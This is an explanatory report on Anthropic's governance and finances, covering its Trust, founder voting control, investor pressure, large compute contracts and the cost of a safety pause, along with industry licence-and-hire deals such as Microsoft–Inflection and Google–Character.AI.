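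The share of the board appointed by the Trust was to grow in stages and reach a majority by September 2027. On 14 April 2026, the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston asked whether the Trust had really elected the promised majority and answered "Kinda".

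When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023, it disclosed that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement, but it did not publish the percentages required. Critics argued that outsiders could not judge how strong the Trust was without knowing how easily investors could override it. If a few large funds could have assembled the votes, the trustees would have had to avoid upsetting them.

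Anthropic defended the structure as experimental and said it might need fixing. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power, because the company expected to have more experience and less need for changes by then. In 2024 it added that Amazon and Google held no voting shares, so their holdings would not count towards the supermajority. This answered concerns about those two companies but was less reassuring about venture capital funds, which could vote and might also have wanted faster growth.

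Since the listing, Anthropic's founders and employees have been the people best placed to override the Trust. Founder LLC holds 50.1% of the general vote, so investors cannot form a shareholder majority without its support. This makes the trustees safer from investors than they were in 2023. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust with the help of the employees, who vote on certain matters through Class E.

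### Have the founders gained more than the Trust?

The founders gained most from the new share structure. They no longer need other shareholders' votes to fill the board seats that the Trust does not, currently three of seven. They can also block a takeover that needs a general shareholder vote. The Trust already had its board majority before the listing, and Class F gave it no new powers.

Founder control has advantages for a company worried about investor pressure. The founders understand the technology and left OpenAI together in 2020 partly over safety. If Anthropic's share price halved because it had delayed a model, other shareholders could not vote them out. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic also expects the structure to make an unwanted merger or tender offer harder.

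But the Trust was also a promise that somebody would check the founders. They run the company, know far more about its models than the trustees do, and may sincerely believe that a risky release serves the mission. In that case, the trustees' main power is to change the board, and the founders could respond by asking employees to help change the Trust.

OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in November 2023 and had to risk their jobs to get Sam Altman back. At Anthropic, a similar revolt could have legal force. Class E gives the most weight to employees who have pledged the most shares to charity, and some of them probably care a great deal about safety. But their charities would receive less if a long delay lowered the share price.

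The founders also have influence over the choice of directors through the nominating committee. The Trust is meant to be independent of management, but because it elects a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

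The Trust's expertise is another weakness. To thezvi, it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have run or overseen large organisations, but neither built his career in AI safety, so they will rely heavily on Anthropic's researchers to tell them when a model is dangerous.

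The founders' power can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without payment. Class A holders would then elect the directors whom the Trust does not choose. The board would also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, making it harder for new investors to win those seats quickly. Class E would also expire, ending the employees' part in overruling the Trust.

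After that, the Trust would probably be the strongest body at Anthropic. But thezvi expects the founders' share to last until well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the trustees will be most independent of the founders only after the most important decisions have been made.

### Gulf money

The voting rules do not protect Anthropic from investors whose money it wants. In July 2025, WIRED reported that Amodei had told staff in a message that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He was unhappy that this would probably enrich dictators. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money.

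Amodei also saw that investors who might join the next funding round would have some soft power even without a vote. He worried that Gulf investors might ask for other things, such as data centres in the region, which he opposed. He planned to accept as much money as he could while refusing any such requests.

That September, Anthropic (2025) named the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, among the significant investors in a $13 billion round. The round valued the company at $183 billion, so the round's investors together bought about 7.1% of it. Forge Global's *anthropic stock* also lists MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, as an investor. Neither investor appears to have received a board seat.

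Amodei appears to have kept to his plan, but the available evidence cannot show whether the prospect of more money made Anthropic more careful about criticising Gulf governments. Anthropic had already changed its position on whose money it would take, and no investor needed a vote to bring that about. Its later success has weakened this kind of leverage, because a company that can raise more than $100 billion in a week does not depend on any one fund.

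### The dispute with the Pentagon

Investors had a more direct reason to press Anthropic in early 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government suggested it might force Anthropic to remove these limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private companies for national defence. The Pentagon's supply-chain label then threatened sales well beyond the Pentagon's own contract, because defence contractors might stop using Claude. Amazon and Google sell Claude through their clouds and also do business with the Pentagon, so they had money at stake on both sides.

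Some investors reportedly urged Anthropic to calm the dispute and settle. They had a reasonable case, since the label could have driven away customers who had no interest in weapons or surveillance. But investors could urge a settlement without asking Anthropic to give up its limits, and some may have objected mainly to how it handled the negotiations.

Anthropic kept the limits and went to court. Its investors had no vote that could force it to settle, and they did not use their strongest leverage, withholding new money. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion, including $5 billion from Amazon, before the dispute was resolved. Axios noted that it was still unresolved in early June.

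Anthropic's fast revenue growth made it easier to resist investors who wanted it to settle with the Pentagon. An investor who stayed out over the dispute risked missing a large gain, and others were ready to take its place. The same investors might have persuaded a lab to settle if it needed their money to pay next month's computing bill.

On 27 August 2026, a federal court in northern California ruled that the supply-chain label was unlawful retaliation and closed the case. Anthropic won, but the ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Two months later, in the filing for its listing, Anthropic still told investors that such disputes could cost it revenue.

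## Anthropic's dependence on its investors for computing and sales

Amazon and Google have no ordinary voting rights at Anthropic, but they supply much of its computing, and nearly half of its revenue comes through their clouds and Microsoft's. Anthropic has also promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, much of which it must pay even if it doesn't use the machines. This makes it expensive for Anthropic to slow down or change suppliers.

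### The largest contracts

The table lists the main contracts in Anthropic's prospectus. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives most of the terms, based on the version of 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports a higher minimum for Google from an amendment a week later. The Broadcom terms come from a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. TPUs are Google's own AI chips.

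| Supplier | Amount | End date | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Same rule, but Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
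| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| Google and others, for more TPUs | Estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery, price and deployment |

Anthropic pays the three cloud companies as they deliver capacity, so it doesn't owe the minimums all at once, but it can't reduce them if demand for Claude falls. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these long obligations with the freedom of Anthropic's customers to leave at any time.

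Booking computing capacity early has worked well for Anthropic so far. In the first half of 2025 it spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later it spent 55% of its revenue, because sales had grown much faster than the costs it had fixed in advance. If sales fell, those fixed costs would hurt it just as quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything. Its annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026), so it still has to grow to pay for what it has ordered.

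### Why the published totals differ

Press estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $518 billion to more than $900 billion. They differ because Anthropic kept signing contracts as the reports came out and because journalists counted different things.

The $518 billion figure came from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. The total covered six suppliers, including SpaceX at $84.5 billion and AMD at about $20 billion. About 80% of it was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, the same as the combined share of Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. In October the Wall Street Journal saw a later draft with more than $600 billion of commitments. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Updated S-1* (2026) reached $750 billion by including up to $150 billion still under negotiation.

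*Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that MarketWatch used the public filing of 26 October to estimate Anthropic's computing commitments at $807 billion. The contracts in the table add up to the same figure with that filing's $114.5 billion for Google Cloud, the top estimate for TPUs, and an additional $20 billion for AMD's chips and $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. MarketWatch therefore probably included money that Anthropic only expected to spend.

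National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) points out that journalists had to make their own estimates because Anthropic had left its table of contractual obligations blank. On 2 November Anthropic filled it in with a total of $895.4 billion, which it raised to $900.9 billion eight days later. These totals exclude deals without fixed amounts, which Anthropic put at another $150 billion to $175 billion. The fixed or maximum amounts for the named suppliers come to about $644 billion, so at least $250 billion must be for other things, presumably including data-centre leases.

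Even the official total exceeds what Anthropic is obligated to pay. It includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, though Anthropic can cancel most of that. The payments are also spread over nearly twenty years, with about half, or $451.6 billion, due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

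### The Amazon contract

In April 2026 Amazon announced that Anthropic would spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud, AWS, for up to five gigawatts of capacity, mainly on Amazon's Trainium chips. According to the prospectus, the minimum is $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. If Anthropic spends less, it must pay Amazon the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if it had spent $95 billion when the contract ended, it would owe Amazon another $15 billion and get no computing for it.

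Anthropic can cancel the contract only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Explained*. Failing to deliver most of the promised machines would probably count, but promoting Amazon's own AI models to Claude's customers probably would not, because Anthropic knew Amazon was a competitor when it signed.

If the minimum applies to the ten years as a whole, Anthropic could use less computing in one year and make it up later, so a short slowdown would cost it nothing extra under this clause. The clause is much more restrictive if Anthropic wants to leave Amazon altogether, or decides for safety reasons to stay much smaller than it planned.

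Amazon has also agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in steps of $5 billion, each tied to a milestone for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. If Anthropic expanded more slowly on Amazon's machines, it might have to wait longer for the next $5 billion. Amazon could also delay the financing if a milestone depended on machines it had to deliver. But the financing covers less than 14% of the minimum Anthropic must pay Amazon, so most of that money has to come from customers or other investors.

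Amazon holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free Anthropic notes that did not convert into shares because they would have taken Amazon over its 12% ownership cap, a limit that Amazon itself can waive. When the notes fall due, Amazon can choose to recover the money by withholding payments it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. Most lenders have to wait for the borrower to pay, but Amazon may be able to repay itself from the money it collects from Claude's customers.

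### Financing that depends on revenue

Google's financing is more directly linked to sales. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion until December 2030 if it satisfies conditions in certain computing contracts and meets targets for revenue over the previous twelve months. Google can defer funding if Anthropic misses a revenue target, though Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets before. According to the prospectus, the $20 billion would fall by up to $10 billion if Google bought shares alongside the listing, which it did. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) gives a higher figure of $30 billion for the funding that Google can tie to revenue.

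Broadcom's terms are harsher. Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom to cover its lease payments, at 9% interest, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. If Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13%, and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would add nearly $1.7 billion a year in interest. For every $1 billion of debt converted, Broadcom would get shares worth about $1.18 billion, and the other shareholders would bear the difference.

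These terms can discourage a safety delay even if nobody at Google or Broadcom objects to it. Low revenue has the same effect on the financing whether Anthropic held back a dangerous model or made a bad one. An exception for safety delays would help, but Anthropic would have to persuade its lenders, who would worry that managers might use it to excuse poor sales.

### Selling through the partners' clouds

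Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, or about $2.16 billion. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue, or about $7.8 billion, came through their clouds and Microsoft's.

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the platforms about $351 million in distribution fees for 2025, or 16 cents for every dollar of these sales. At the same rate, the fees for the first half of 2026 would be about $1.25 billion. In return, Anthropic gets easier access to a large number of customers. More than 100,000 customers run Claude on AWS, and a company with an AWS account can get Anthropic's full developer platform without signing another contract or setting up another payment method.

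Amazon can also see which customers buy Claude through AWS and how much they use, which would help it decide where to offer its own models and at what price. Suppose a bank spends $100 million a year on Claude through AWS, and Amazon keeps $16 million of it. If Amazon persuaded the bank to switch to an Amazon model for $80 million a year, Amazon would keep $64 million more annually, ignoring computing costs.

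Amazon's shares in Anthropic make this less attractive. Including options and other promised shares, the listing price valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, or about 18.5 times its annualised revenue. At that multiple, losing the bank might reduce Anthropic's value by about $1.9 billion and the value of Amazon's stake by about $200 million. Amazon would need roughly three years of extra sales to make up the loss. Amazon might still go ahead if it expected to keep the bank for longer than that, or if it thought the bank would soon leave Claude anyway.

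Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that relying on so few partners creates "complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest", and that these could affect its access to computing. It also warned that the incentives of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so these warnings are not evidence that a partner has abused its position.

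### What a six-month halt in training would cost

Suppose Anthropic stops training new models for six months because it fears the next one could be dangerous. It had $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, or about $35.4 billion over six months if it pays at an even rate. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026. Some of this work, such as safety research, would continue during a halt, so this example assumes that half of Anthropic's computing would become idle.

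Under its take-or-pay terms, Anthropic would owe about $17.7 billion for those machines whether or not it used them, so the halt would not increase its bills. If it paid only for the computing it used, stopping would save that money, which would be a good financial argument for waiting.

Anthropic could instead use the machines to serve customers. It runs its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says it has consistently had more demand than it could meet. At late October's annualised sales rate, it would earn $40.5 billion in six months. If the additional machines let it sell 25% more, it would earn another $10.1 billion, or about $9.3 billion after the cloud providers' fees, reducing the wasted money to about $8.4 billion. To recover all $17.7 billion, it would have to sell about 47% more instead of 25%.

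Anthropic probably could not find customers for all of the spare computing. Serving customers took at most 27% of its computing in the first half of 2026, so adding half of the total would nearly triple the amount available to them. Customers waiting for capacity would use some of it, and lower prices would attract more customers but reduce what Anthropic earns from existing ones.

The greater cost might come after the halt. If other labs kept training and Anthropic's sales were 20% lower for a year because its models had fallen behind, it would lose about $16.2 billion, almost as much as the cost of the idle machines. If all the leading labs stopped together, Anthropic would avoid most of this loss.

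Anthropic could afford such a halt. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed its listing and that the underwriters had bought another 147 million shares. The listing, including those shares, and the private placement brought in nearly $118 billion before fees. The $17.7 billion would be about 7% of these proceeds and the September balance combined.

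A short halt might not breach the revenue targets either. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the year to September 2026. If sales stayed at their late-October rate, revenue for the year to March 2027 would be about $69 billion, because the weaker earlier months would drop out of the total. The targets may rise just as steeply, but a company growing this fast has more room to pause than one whose sales are flat.

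Anthropic has nevertheless told investors that it does not intend to slow down alone. Amodei has argued that AI labs should pace the development of their most advanced models. According to thezvi, Anthropic promises in the prospectus to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but makes the rest of the plan depend on the whole industry. Anthropic also claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to speed up its research.

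Anthropic's dependence on Amazon and Google does not mean that they stopped it from slowing down. A lab with no outside investors would face the same rivals and could also decide against slowing down, but it could choose to stay small and accept a lower income. Anthropic has less freedom to do that because it needs to keep growing to pay for the computing it has ordered. Its own managers signed those contracts, so the pressure comes partly from their decision to expand so fast.

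### How well several suppliers protect Anthropic

Anthropic has written software that spreads its work across Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. If Amazon charged too much for new capacity, Anthropic could run its next project on TPUs without rewriting all its software. It also sells Claude on the three largest clouds, so a customer who dislikes one can use another.

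This protection is much weaker when computing is scarce. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter of 2026, demand exceeded what it had booked, and it bought $5 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices than under its long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) linked this purchase to the company's move from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations in the same quarter, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so it could afford the expensive computing. But replacing all of Amazon's or Google's supply at short notice would have cost far more, and Anthropic might not have found enough machines.

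Anthropic is also less diversified than the number of suppliers suggests. Its Broadcom leases are for Google's TPUs, which Broadcom helps design. Google Cloud and the Broadcom leases together account for about $282 billion, not counting the additional TPUs that Anthropic expects to buy. Anthropic would still rely on Google to keep developing the chips and the software that runs on them, although Google could not simply switch off machines that Anthropic leases from another company.

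Anthropic plans to reduce this dependence through a strategy called Anthropic Direct, in which it will lease more computing equipment directly while other companies provide the land, power and day-to-day operation of data centres. This should leave fewer decisions to cloud companies that sell rival models. The strategy does little to reduce the cost of a halt, because Anthropic still has to pay for the equipment when it isn't in use.

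The suppliers have a lot to lose too. As Zinner notes, a minimum payment gives a supplier the right to be paid, but does not guarantee that Anthropic will have the money. "Guaranteed" is therefore too strong a word when Veni Dhir, an investor at ADP Ventures, calls the infrastructure companies the "biggest guaranteed winners" in Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026).

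Broadcom is the partner most exposed to a default by Anthropic. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company's $63 billion purchase of Broadcom equipment, which the company will lease to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover any gap between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and what the equipment sells for. For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $19 billion, Broadcom would owe $10 billion. Its maximum liability is about $43 billion. TPUs may be hard to lease to anyone else because fewer customers can use them than Nvidia's chips. Broadcom would therefore have a strong reason to give Anthropic more time if it were in trouble.

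Amazon has both a customer and a large investment to protect. It built its Rainier data-centre campus for Anthropic's models, and its stake in Anthropic was worth about $160 billion at the listing price. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's computing and Anthropic lost a quarter of its value, Amazon would lose $40 billion on its shares, more than three years of average payments under the contract. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in November that the company planned to hold its shares for a long time, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*.

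An outright cut-off is therefore unlikely, but Amazon could apply milder pressure while harming itself much less. It could give its own researchers the first batch of a new chip, or negotiate slowly over extra capacity. A delay of a few weeks would hardly affect the value of its shares, and Anthropic might be unable to prove that the delay was deliberate.

### SpaceX as a supplier and a rival

SpaceX became one of Anthropic's main suppliers within a few months. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which describes agreements from May 2026 worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. By October the companies had signed further deals, and Anthropic expected to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was delivered in December. Anthropic's entire computing bill in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, or about $1.9 billion a month.

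Because SpaceX also owns xAI, Elon Musk can weigh Anthropic's payments against xAI's need for chips. SpaceX was training xAI's Grok 5 at Colossus II, which is also one of the two sites where it agreed to supply Anthropic with computing. Google and Amazon make rival models too, but each has a large stake in Anthropic. SpaceX was not among the seven companies that bought shares in the private placement. Unless it got a stake some other way, it would lose only the rent if Anthropic did badly, and xAI might win some of Anthropic's customers.

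The short notice period gives SpaceX its strongest leverage. Once the initial periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can end the agreements with 90 days' notice, without having to show that Anthropic did anything wrong. Anthropic normally books computing at least a year ahead, so it would struggle to replace that much capacity in three months. SpaceX could therefore threaten to end the agreements to get a higher price. Amazon and Google are less able to do this with capacity already under contract, because Anthropic has long agreements with them.

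SpaceX would give up about $37 billion a year if it carried out the threat, so it would probably want another customer or an urgent use for the chips first. Musk may also be glad to help Anthropic compete with OpenAI, which he has fought in court. But his reasons could change quickly if Grok 5 did well and xAI needed more computing to serve its customers, because the chips might then be worth more to him than Anthropic's rent.

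Anthropic benefits from the short notice period too. SpaceX is the only supplier in the table that Anthropic could stop paying during a long halt without first showing a breach or default. Once the initial periods had ended, if Anthropic gave notice on the first day of a six-month halt, it would pay about $9.3 billion for the first three months and save the same amount over the next three. It might not get the machines back, because SpaceX could give them to xAI or another customer. Anthropic can limit the risk by using SpaceX's machines for experiments it could postpone and serving its customers from capacity that suppliers cannot withdraw on 90 days' notice.

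## Deals that moved staff and licences from Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Anthropic can bargain with its suppliers because investors have given it so much money, but several smaller labs ran short in 2024. Large technology firms made licence-and-hire deals with them, licensing their technology and hiring their leading staff while the start-ups stayed legally independent. Microsoft made the first prominent deal of this kind with Inflection in March 2024, four months after offering jobs to everyone at OpenAI.

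### How Microsoft got Inflection's team

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and its main product was Pi, a free chatbot meant to be a friendly companion. Fortune (2024) reported that Inflection raised $1.3 billion in 2023. Microsoft was already an investor and had given Inflection a line of credit.

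The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the agreements, with the sums redacted. Microsoft offered jobs to all of Inflection's employees, and almost all of them accepted. Suleyman became chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI. Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and paid Inflection and its shareholders to waive any legal claims over the hiring. It increased Inflection's credit line and agreed to lend back some of the engineers temporarily, because Inflection's new staff needed their help.

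Microsoft could have hired the same people without paying Inflection, but it would have risked a lawsuit. It told the CMA that it wanted the licence so that its new employees could use what they knew without being sued. Microsoft also would not make the job offers until Inflection signed the waiver. The shareholders' main leverage was therefore the threat of litigation, and they could be paid only once for giving it up.

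Microsoft said it did not want to buy all of Inflection because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not need the users or brand of Inflection's chatbot, Pi.

### Where the $650 million went

Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, as Lessin, Mascarenhas and Holmes reported in *Microsoft Agreed to Pay Inflection $650 Million While Hiring Its Staff*. Of this, $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for the waiver, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*. A source told Fast Company Middle East that the deal was probably worth more than $1 billion, including the new employees' pay. Suleyman's Microsoft shares vest over ten years, which gives him a reason to stay.

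Inflection used the licence fee to repay investors. They were due $1.10 or $1.50 for every dollar they had invested, and could keep their shares, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, according to Om.co (2024), so even $1.10 on every dollar would have cost $1.65 billion, which is $1 billion more than the $650 million Microsoft paid. Inflection must have had a lot of cash left or repaid only some of its investors. *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* (Hu and Varghese) named the investment firms Greylock and Dragoneer and mentioned "some other investors".

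Inflection kept its name, its code and Pi. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, it turned to selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 it announced a limit on how many messages free users could send Pi, to reduce the strain on its chips. Microsoft pointed out that Inflection still owned its technology and could license it to anyone. But as the CMA noted, AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it, and Inflection's team now worked for Microsoft. The UK and German authorities both treated the deal as a merger, though neither blocked it.

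### Adept and Character.AI

Amazon made a similar deal in June 2024 with Adept, which was building AI agents that could operate software. Google followed in August with Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities.

| | Adept and Amazon | Character.AI and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Prior tie | No known stake; Microsoft and Nvidia were investors | Google had reportedly discussed investing; both founders had worked there |
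| Payment | Reportedly $330 million | Reportedly $2.7 billion |
| Staff moved | About two-thirds, including all the founders | Both founders and 30 researchers, out of roughly 130 employees |
| Licence | Non-exclusive; models, datasets and other technology | Non-exclusive; its language models at the time |
| What the company did next | Sold AI agents to businesses, with about 20 staff | Kept its chatbots but stopped building its own models |

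Albergotti reported in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back* (2024) that Adept's investors would roughly recover the $414 million they had put in, and that the company would receive about $25 million. Those sums come to about $439 million. If Amazon paid $330 million, the figure Siegler gives in *About Those "Hackquisitions"*, Adept probably supplied the other $109 million from its own cash. David Luan, the chief executive, oversaw the repayment even though he was leaving for Amazon. He had good reason to keep investors happy, since he might want their money for a future company, but less reason to care how much was left for Adept.

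Character.AI's investors did much better. They received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the last funding round, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. The company used Google's money to buy them out and gave ownership to its employees, EM360Tech reported. Google paid roughly $84 million for each of the 32 people who moved. It probably cared most about Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

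Google licensed Character.AI's technology instead of buying the company, but it still faced lawsuits over the chatbots. According to Fortune (2026), families sued both companies over harm to teenagers who had used them, including some who died by suicide, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

### Why a lab accepts

AI start-ups often face large bills for computing and staff before they have much revenue, GeekWire noted in its report on the Adept deal. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was free, and in February 2024 it ranked tenth among 14 chatbots by UK web visits. Its traffic barely grew that spring, while traffic to many of its rivals grew. Adept had raised more than $400 million but had no successful commercial product, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* (2024). Character.AI had millions of users, but Huang reported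 that larger rivals were moving into its market.

Suppose investors have put $400 million into a lab. It has $150 million left and spends $25 million a month, so it will run out in six months. A large firm offers it $300 million for a licence and a waiver, and wants to hire 40 of its 60 employees. If the directors accept, the lab will have $450 million, enough to repay the investors and keep $50 million. If they refuse and the 40 people leave anyway, it will have $150 million and technology that is going out of date.

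Refusing the deal would turn out better for the directors only if the staff stayed and someone else offered money within six months. Like OpenAI's directors in 2023, they can't order anyone to stay, and California, where many AI labs are based, generally does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. If the founders want to leave, even directors who care a great deal about the lab's future may conclude that accepting is the responsible choice.

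A public benefit purpose does little to prevent such deals. It binds the directors, but not the employees or the firm that hires them. Inflection's directors could have refused the deal on behalf of the public and still lost the team. Only the shareholders could have sued to enforce the purpose, and they were getting their money back. The hired staff continued much of their work on consumer AI at Microsoft, which has no public benefit purpose.

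An investor's ordinary consent rights, such as the power to block a merger, may not cover a deal made up of a non-exclusive licence and a series of resignations. A consent right over any large licence would be more useful, but mainly for negotiating a higher price.

A lab with loyal leaders and enough money can refuse such a deal. According to Siegler, Meta tried to make one with Safe Superintelligence, the lab that Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, but Sutskever refused. Meta then hired the lab's chief executive, Daniel Gross, who wanted to leave, but the lab kept the rest of its team.

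### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta spent nearly $15 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, which prepares the data that labs use to train their models. The deal valued Scale at about $30 billion. Meta got non-voting shares, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI group.

Scale also sold its services to Meta's competitors. *What Happens When Unicorns Exist, But Don't Exit* (Siegel Singh, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Google, Scale's largest client, ended their contracts because they feared Meta would learn their secrets. The data a lab orders can show which skills it wants its next model to have. Denying Meta a vote did not reassure these customers, because they were worried about what Meta might find out.

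The loss of other customers also hurt Meta, which bore 49% of the resulting fall in Scale's value. Meta evidently thought Wang and his colleagues were worth that risk. The reaction matters to other suppliers to AI labs because a large investment from one customer can drive away the rest.

### Larger deals in 2025 and 2026

Large firms have kept making these deals, and the payments have grown. They made at least six between March 2024 and July 2025, according to rokosbas' *The Reverse Acqui-Hire Era*. In one, Amazon paid $380 million for a licence from the robotics start-up Covariant and hired its three founders and a quarter of its staff.

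In July 2025 Google paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI coding tools, and hired its chief executive, a co-founder and several researchers, according to National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*. OpenAI had earlier agreed to buy Windsurf, but that deal collapsed. Siegler suggests Microsoft may have been the reason.

In December 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, in a much larger deal, reportedly worth $20 billion. Groq was developing an alternative to the Nvidia chips that many AI labs depend on, so the deal may affect the labs' choice of suppliers. Siegler thinks the technology licence matters more in this deal than in the earlier ones. His June 2026 review names no comparable deal struck that year, though it mentions some smaller or newer ones.

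### Are these deals fair?

Albergotti makes the best case for these deals. He argues that Amazon wanted only Adept's people and could have hired them without paying its investors. The payment let the founders leave without abandoning their backers, and Adept could still try to build a business. He argues that discouraging such deals would either keep people from working where they want or make investors more cautious about funding start-ups. The researchers also gained access to far more computing power than a small company could afford. A person whose name the CMA withheld told the regulator that the Inflection deal let the team continue their work with Microsoft's resources.

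This is a good answer to the complaint that investors lost out, since some might otherwise have lost everything, but a weaker one to the complaint that large firms use the structure to avoid merger review. US authorities review most acquisitions worth more than $133.9 million, according to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With "acqui-hiring" In The Tech Sector*. Companies often believe they need not report a deal consisting only of job offers and a non-exclusive licence, so officials may not hear of it until the staff have moved. These deals can close almost at once, without the months it can take to clear a normal purchase.

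That speed helps a lab that is running out of cash, because its staff may leave while it waits for approval, but it also helps a buyer that wants to remove a competitor. *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the FTC's top antitrust official said in March 2026 that the deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting requirements. By September the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal for that purpose, according to *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026).

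Ordinary employees have the strongest complaint about these deals. People often accept lower pay at a start-up because they hope to make money from their shares when the company is sold. Siegel Singh argues that these deals reward investors and a few chosen staff first and usually leave out the rest. If enough people expect this, start-ups will find it harder to hire.

How much the remaining employees get depends on the terms of the deal. Those at Character.AI became owners of a company that had lost its founders and best-known researchers. Days after the deal, about 100 of them questioned the interim chief executive about the company's future at a staff retreat, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025). At Windsurf, the people Google did not hire apparently got nothing at first. After a public backlash, another start-up, Cognition,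 rescued them. A start-up's board could reduce the problem by insisting that every shareholder receive part of the licence fee, and it has the most leverage before it signs the waiver.

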